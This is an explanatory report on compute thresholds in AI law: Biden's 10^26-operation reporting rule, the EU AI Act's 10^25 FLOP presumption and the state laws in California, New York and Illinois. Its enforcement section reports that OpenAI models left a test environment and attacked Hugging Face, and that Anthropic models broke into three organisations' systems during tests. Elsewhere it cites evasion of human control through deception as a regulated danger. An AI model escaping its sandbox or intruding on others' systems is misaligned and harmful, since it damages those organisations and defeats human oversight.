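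The order left open some questions about how to count operations. Commerce had learned from its first chip rule that it needed to define an operation, and the order defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. In programming, an assignment stores a value, so the definition, read literally, would count steps that the usual 6ND estimate leaves out. The order also counted operations on whole numbers, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to an integer format. But section 4.2 did not mention the bit length of the numbers, which total processing performance takes into account for chips.

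That omission could have mattered for a large cluster. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have been just under the threshold if regulators counted 16-bit operations and at nearly double the threshold if they counted 8-bit operations. The order referred to a cluster's maximum capacity "for training AI", but that doesn't establish which format to count, because developers can train with either.

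### The Defense Production Act as legal basis

A president needs a statute's authority to impose a reporting duty on private companies by executive order. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards the needs of national defence. Section 4.2 of the order connects the safety reports to this law about supply by giving their purpose as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence and critical infrastructure.

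This was a broad reading of the Act. GZERO Media's *Biden plays big brother for AI* described the Act as granting sweeping powers that, in Biden's view, let him rein in the most powerful models.

For cloud computing, the order used a different legal basis, the emergency powers that presidents had already invoked against foreign hackers. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The interim test combined two of the order's thresholds, covering models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. It would not have covered a model trained on a smaller cluster, however many operations the training used.

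### Where the number came from

The figure of 10^26 appeared in July 2023, more than three months before the order, in the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for "frontier AI", which it defined as highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, law, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, three companies that would have to comply with such rules.

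They reasoned that nobody could reliably predict which models would be dangerous, so regulators should assume that the next generation might be. One initial way to identify these models was to look for training runs above some very large amount of compute. Developers plan this amount carefully before a run, for technical and financial reasons, so a regulator could ask about it in advance. The paper's appendix gave 10^26 FLOP as an example and estimated that a run of this size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone.

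Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their definition of frontier AI wasn't precise enough for regulation, and that it was not their role to decide exactly which models a law should cover. They also expected that the scope of regulation would eventually have to depend on more than compute, because better data or a new algorithm can also produce a leading model.

Besides the number, the order shares three of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities, which appear in its definition of a dual-use foundation model: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, powerful cyber attacks, and escape from human control. The paper's wording for the last of these, "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", is close to the order's "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Two groups are unlikely to have come up with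 that phrase independently, so somebody who worked on the order probably had the paper at hand, or another text that shared its wording. This is an inference from the two documents, and it doesn't identify who brought the phrase or the number into the White House.

The number next appeared in the Senate, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. Jeff Alstott was a senior information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and had previously worked on technology at the White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) recommended that the government require companies to protect powerful models from theft. He suggested that the requirement could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before".

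Alstott's remark is the closest thing to a public explanation of the number. It suggests that supporters chose 10^26 by looking at the largest existing models and going higher, not because they had evidence that danger begins there. This is consistent with the estimate for GPT-4, then the best-known large model, of about 2 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, so 10^26 was the next power of ten that would not. Some researchers proposed 10^27 instead. No White House explanation has turned up for 10^26 or for the order's other two numbers.

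The origin of the threshold for biological models is even harder to trace. Alstott spent much of his testimony on the danger that AI could help someone start a pandemic, but he suggested no compute figure for models trained on biological data. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from their definition of frontier AI and thought more targeted rules might suit such models better.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had testified before the same Senate committee in March 2023. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and what its owners used it for, but he gave no threshold. RAND's witnesses therefore began to use the number between March and September, and the white paper came out in that period. The white paper listed no RAND affiliations. RAND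 may have taken the figure from the paper, or both may have taken it from discussions among the same researchers.

### The dispute over RAND's role

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, cited the report in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico had found that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. The scientist was presumably Alstott, who held that title. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly admitted RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

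Cruz thought the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies, and he saw a conflict of interest. Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A RAND adjunct had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had given RAND $16 million in a year to study the potential risks of advanced AI. The letter is hostile, and much of it accuses the Biden administration of using AI rules to censor Americans. It is good evidence of what Cruz believed and asked, but it repeats Politico's findings second-hand.

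RAND describes a smaller role. In Cruz's account, a spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions, which Cruz took as an attempt to play down its work. In September 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had offered technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. RAND doesn't deny that it contributed, so these statements are compatible with most of what Cruz reported. The disagreement is about how much of the text RAND wrote.

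Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony. It covers much of the same ground, but some of its measures are considerably weaker:

| Subject | Alstott's recommendation | Section 4.2 of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Report those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who uses them | Report those above 10^20 operations per second; propose rules on foreign cloud customers |
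| Security of models above 10^26 operations | Require responsible security procedures | Report the measures taken |
| Dangerous capabilities | Independent assessment, with the option of holding back an unsafe model | Report the results of red-team tests |

Ten thousand H100s have a combined rated speed of about 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the order's cluster threshold. At a third of that speed, they would take nearly a year to reach 10^26 operations. Alstott's threshold would have covered almost any cluster that could train a reportable model within a year, while the order covered only those that could do so in about five weeks or less. If RAND did draft section 4, either somebody in the government made it milder or RAND's draft was already milder than Alstott's testimony.

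If a training run of 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, the reporting duty for general models fell on companies that could afford such a run, and small competitors had nothing to report. The threshold therefore also fits poorly with the claim that the order protected established companies. But as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so a fixed threshold would have covered more of them over time unless Commerce raised it.

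The argument about influence has continued since the order ended. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan while working at the White House. Buchanan later became one of the main figures behind the chip controls. Both men came from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan replied that he had broken no rules and had taken direction only from the president and his senior staff. The report is about hiring and doesn't mention the compute threshold.

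### What the threshold did before its revocation

Commerce's 90-day deadline was 28 January 2024. Around then, GZERO Media reported that the administration was preparing to make companies disclose how much computing power they used and how they tested for safety. There seems to be no public account of which companies reported under the order or what they sent, so it is unclear how much useful information the government gained from the threshold.

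The rules meant to make the reporting duty permanent took longer. On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule on foreign customers of cloud companies. The bureau wrote that the criteria for a large model might include pre-training compute, but gave no figure. On 11 September 2024, two days before Cruz's letter, it proposed a second rule, covering the reports on models and clusters. Developers would have had to describe their training activities, red-team results and safety measures, much as section 4.2 already required.

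Both rules were still proposals when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order within hours. The interim numbers had been in the order for just under 15 months, and Commerce had not replaced them. On 23 January, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy.

President Clinton had to keep the MTOPS controls because they were in a statute, but Biden's threshold was in an executive order, which a later president could revoke. RAND researchers warned of this in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quotes in his letter, and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation. Congress did not put the threshold into law, though California later used the same number in a statute.

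Before the revocation, no model was publicly known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, updated after Trump took office, still reported no known model above the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model whose developer had published its training compute, used a little over a third of that amount. Companies may still have had something to report, because the duty also covered planned training runs and several leading developers kept their compute figures secret.

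Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the revocation. xAI did not publish the figures needed to calculate its training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at several times 10^26 operations. Most of the training probably took place while the order was still in force. A run of 4 × 10^26 operations, for example, would take 46 days on a cluster at the order's threshold running at full theoretical speed, and about four and a half months at a third of that speed. A cluster twice as large would still need more than two months at the slower rate. If most of the training did take place under Biden's order, xAI would have had to tell the government about the run, but whether it did so is not public.

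## The 10^25 threshold in the EU AI Act

By the time Biden's threshold lapsed with his order, the European Union had put a lower one, 10^25 operations, into the AI Act, which is still in force. The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the figure without a new law. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing it, although several governments and experts had asked it to.

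### How a compute figure entered the law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Large language models fit badly into this scheme because people can use them for almost anything. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

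In the negotiating position it settled in June 2023, the Parliament wanted safety duties for all foundation models, the term then used for large general-purpose models. *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) lists cybersecurity, content moderation and AI safety among the matters the Parliament had meant to regulate for all of them. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy pressed the Council's presidency to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct. France had a young developer of such models, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

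Negotiators reached a deal on the whole Act in December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks. According to Agence Europe, they had settled the rules for foundation models in the first 22 hours, between the afternoon of 6 December and midday on the 7th. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would face strict safety rules, while the rest would have lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright.

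Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had won, because the rules stayed binding and the codes would only supplement them. Hacker's account suggests a more even result. The Parliament got binding safety rules, but only for models above the threshold, and very few models were above it at the time.

The participants quoted by Agence Europe celebrated the deal but did not explain the 10^25 threshold. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said it had been "long and intense, but the effort was worth it". Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, called the deal a historic achievement. The article described 10^25 as a measure of computing speed, confusing FLOP with FLOP/s.

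The Act explains why it uses compute, but not why it sets the threshold at 10^25. There is also no record of who proposed that number, what other values the negotiators considered, or whether they took the idea from Biden's order, which was then less than six weeks old. The best clue is that the American threshold was the next power of ten above GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the European one was the next below. Hacker thought 10^25 covered GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models. The negotiators may therefore have wanted to include the best models already on the market, but this is a guess based on the numbers.

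### Presumption, notification and rebuttal

Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities in a model that doesn't exist yet, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

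The legislators gave their reasoning in *Recital 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. They called compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and acknowledged that the full range of capabilities might become clear only after release. They described the figure as an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as the technology changes and supplemented with benchmarks.

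Article 52 requires a provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it expects providers to estimate the total compute before a large training run starts, since they allocate computing power in advance. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, including after the model's release.

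The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission also advises the provider to describe the model's design, size and training data. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safety measures don't count as grounds, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider has to manage.

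The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the original information turns out to have been misleading.

Rebutting the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities should become easier as larger models appear, because those capabilities are defined relative to the best models. The Commission also says it will take into account how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was near the top of the field in 2023, but by 2026 its provider could point to many stronger models. The Commission can therefore exempt such models one at a time without changing the threshold, though each provider still has to notify the Commission and prepare a case.

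### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class when its training compute is under 10^25. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include:

- the quality or size of the training data
- the number of business users and other users
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
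- its autonomy and the tools it can use.

This route covers cases that a count of operations would miss, such as a small model that millions of people use or one that performs far better than expected for its compute. But the Commission has to assess each model separately and give reasons. In these cases the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons, and it can ask again six months after each refusal.

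The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold if the provider failed to report it. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine for the missing notification. In April 2026, the Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explained how to submit notifications but did not list the models that providers had notified or the Commission had designated.

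### What the classification requires

The Commission uses a second, lower compute figure to decide what counts as a general-purpose model at all. Together, the two figures produce this scheme for models that generate language, images or video:

| Training compute | Usual classification | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None under this chapter |
| More than 10^23, up to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
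| More than 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus notification, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

Crossing 10^25 has an extra effect on open models. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

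Most large developers use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that follow harmonised standards, the official technical standards for EU laws, get stronger protection because the Act presumes that they comply. But as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models. Providers above the threshold, whose models are presumed to pose systemic risk, therefore cannot rely on a presumption of compliance.

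### How the Commission counts compute

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The 10^23 threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, and a recital mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission wanted a test that small companies could apply easily, and chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, records that the draft suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its small example models were unrepresentative,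 because universities and nonprofits had trained them purely for research.

The remaining examples show that a smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and leaves it below the 10^23 line. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and puts it above the line.

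The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather is not a general-purpose model, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A broadly capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose.

For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines settle several questions that Biden's order left open:

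| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model, including red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training of a larger "parent" model whose behaviour this one learns to imitate |
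| | Failed experiments that only teach the researchers something |

The treatment of parent models matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose a company uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of private training text. Writing text needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

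The small model's total includes this amount, but not the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large one. The small model can therefore gain some of the abilities of a model above the threshold while staying well below it.

Unlike the US formula for chips, the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can train faster, but its total number of operations doesn't change.

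Providers can choose how to estimate compute as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider whose best estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The guidelines describe the same two methods that OpenAI compared on AlexNet, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture.

The Commission accepts the 6ND formula for some large "dense" models, in which each token passes through all the parameters, but its footnote on when the formula applies appears to contain a mistake. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the Commission cites, shows that attention adds little compute as long as the *width* of the model is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in view. The Commission instead compares the *number of parameters* with that figure. Any model with a billion parameters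 passes this test easily, even when attention takes most of the compute. For example, with a width of 4,096 and 128,000 tokens in view, attention takes about 2.6 times as much compute as everything else. If a provider trained at that length and relied on the footnote, its estimate could fall far outside the 30% margin.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, so the Commission set another compute test. The company normally becomes a provider if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original has systemic risk, the new provider takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

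The Commission chose a fraction of the original model's training compute because the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would have treated large and small models differently. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold itself. If a company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

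Few companies are likely to reach a third of the original compute, since Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1%. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule covers only outside companies. If the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and counts all the compute together.

These rules do not seem to have changed in 2026. In late August, the European Commission still offered the July 2025 guidelines for download. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, the date of the existing guidelines. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses. The amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

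### Early criticism from Hacker and Clark

Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, published his statement within two days of the deal. He welcomed the safety rules but said the threshold was too high. He wrote that models trained with about 10^24 FLOP, such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, already posed safety and cybersecurity risks. Under the deal they would face only the minimum duties, which he called "extremely toothless". He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP. To show that companies could afford this, he cited an estimate by The Future Society, a nonprofit, that compliance would cost about 1% of such a model's development costs.

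Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, came at the number from the other side in March 2024. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has to comply with the Act. He calculated what it would cost to reach the threshold with Nvidia H100 chips, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the rated speed and paying $2 per chip per hour. Each chip would perform 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour:

10^25 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 3.47 million chip-hours ≈ $6.9 million

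Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $10.4 million. The same calculation for the American threshold gives $104 million. Probably very few companies had spent that much on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. Clark guessed that Mistral's latest large model was already above the European threshold, and predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected.

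With 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 is half as fast, which raises his cost estimate to about $21 million. Many companies could still afford that, so his conclusion doesn't change.

His prediction has held up well, at least for the number of models. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), Epoch AI's estimates put OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 above the threshold by February 2025. The negotiators' expectations aren't on record, so it's unclear how far the count has exceeded them. Hacker's complaint that the rules covered almost nothing became much weaker as training runs grew. His other point, that models around 10^24 are risky enough to regulate, doesn't depend on how many larger models exist.

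### The dispute over updating the number

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure, though the Parliament or the Council can object. Article 51 requires such acts "when necessary" to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art as technology develops, for example through algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

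Better algorithms and more efficient hardware can justify moving the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold should fall if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 operations cheaper, so more companies reach the threshold, and it should rise if the aim is to cover only the leaders. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which supports raising the number. But under Recital 111, thresholds should also be strong predictors of risk, and a model that could help with a cyberattack in 2023 can still do harm after stronger models are released.

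Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that by mid-2025 France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of serious risks from the technology, also supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the classification. Article 52 already allowed a rebuttal, so they presumably wanted a more practical one. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September. It preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, where the number would have been open to negotiation with the Parliament and the governments.

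The future of the compute threshold was still open in February 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing press reports, describes an internal Commission note that included a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission put procedural rules for enforcement first and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that meant a delay beyond 2026. This order keeps the Commission dependent on the threshold, because it needs better criteria before it can rely less on compute.

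*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating it. One practical argument for waiting is that a company planning a training run needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes, and frequent changes would make that harder. But each extra notification takes up the time of officials who could be examining the most capable models.

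### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year of the duties, the Commission could not punish providers for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

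The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August and describes two sets. One concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Commission's AI Office. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives the same figure for both sets combined, so it is unclear how many companies were asked about safety.

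The requests followed incidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She also said that a company that considers its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

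The exact threshold makes little difference in these cases. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had models above 10^25 by early 2025. Both companies would probably still have to answer questions about safety if the threshold were ten times higher. The copyright requests don't depend on the threshold, because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. The threshold matters most for smaller developers whose models are not far above it, since they would no longer have the safety duties if the Commission raised it.

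By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission has announced no fines under these rules and is still working on the procedure for imposing them. Under a draft described in Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026), the Commission would have five years to fine a company for a breach. Each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The draft would also let companies see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

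## State laws and the 2026 federal order

President Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the federal use of the 10^26-operation threshold, but California's legislators had already copied the figure into a bill. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had laws for models above that threshold, with an added criterion based on the developer's revenue. Trump's order of June 2026 contains no compute figure and instead relies on a classified test of cyber capabilities.

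### SB 1047 and its cost test

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, just over three months after Biden signed his order. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) uses the order's thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. Biden's order only required companies to report, but SB 1047 would have required a developer, before starting to train a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

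The bill covered a model only if the training also cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. According to Inside Global Tech, this cost test was meant to exclude small companies.

Jack Clark's assumptions about chip prices show how the two tests would have worked together. At $2 per hour for an H100, with 16-bit arithmetic and no allowance for failed runs, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If the price fell to $1, the same run would cost about $69 million, and the bill would no longer cover it because a developer could use up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective threshold as computing got cheaper, without officials having to change it.

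The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have let the state's Government Operations Agency change the compute figure, and would have required it to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 2027 and every year after that. The agency could not have changed the cost test, which would have risen only with inflation. If it had lowered the compute figure to 10^25, most of the models newly above that figure would still have been outside the bill because they cost too little.

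### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations or by their actual risks. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that it held large models to strict standards even for the most basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

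Newsom's complaints imply that the bill covered too little, because it left out small models, and too much, because it included basic functions. Moving the threshold would have made one of these problems worse. A rule based on a model's use would avoid the second problem, but it can't apply before the model exists, and SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions before training. Newsom didn't propose another way to pick out models at that stage. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

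### How SB 53 kept the number

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In its final report of June 2025, the group called thresholds imperfect but necessary. It advised lawmakers to choose thresholds that suit the purpose of each rule, and to provide a way to change both the number and the metric. Under this advice, a law could still use compute as long as the metric could be replaced later.

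With his next bill, SB 53, Wiener tried to put the group's recommendations into law. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, describes a version in which 10^26 operations was the only test. Under that version, the Attorney General could have replaced the definition by regulation from 2027. At the hearing, the committee proposed adding a test of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

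By September the bill was considerably weaker. In a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that legislators had made to meet the objections of opponents:

- They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the Attorney General's power to change the definition.
- They dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030.
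- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, still opposed it.

The September analysis also misdescribes SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, as does Inside Global Tech. The bills set the threshold as a total number of operations. A cluster that could run 10^26 operations per second would need about 100 billion H100s.

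Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets two levels of duties. Any developer of a model above 10^26 training operations must publish a short report when it releases the model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", which is one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

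Newsom criticised compute thresholds in 2024 but accepted one in 2025, most likely because misclassifying a model would now have much smaller consequences. Under SB 1047, a developer with a harmless model above the threshold would have had to pay for audits and prepare a shutdown procedure. Under SB 53, it mainly has to publish documents, which most leading developers already did voluntarily. The revenue test and the support of his own experts probably helped too.

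### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York was already working on its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that it set a model threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, and applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

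New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it substantially, according to her signing memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's rules on which models are covered. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

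Illinois followed on 7 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the thresholds in the three states "materially identical". Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement California considered and dropped.

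| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Cost or revenue test | Training cost above $100 million, for all duties | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
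| What counts towards compute | Training; a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Who may update the threshold | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature, with yearly recommendations from an office in the Department of Financial Services | The legislature, with yearly recommendations from the emergency management agency |
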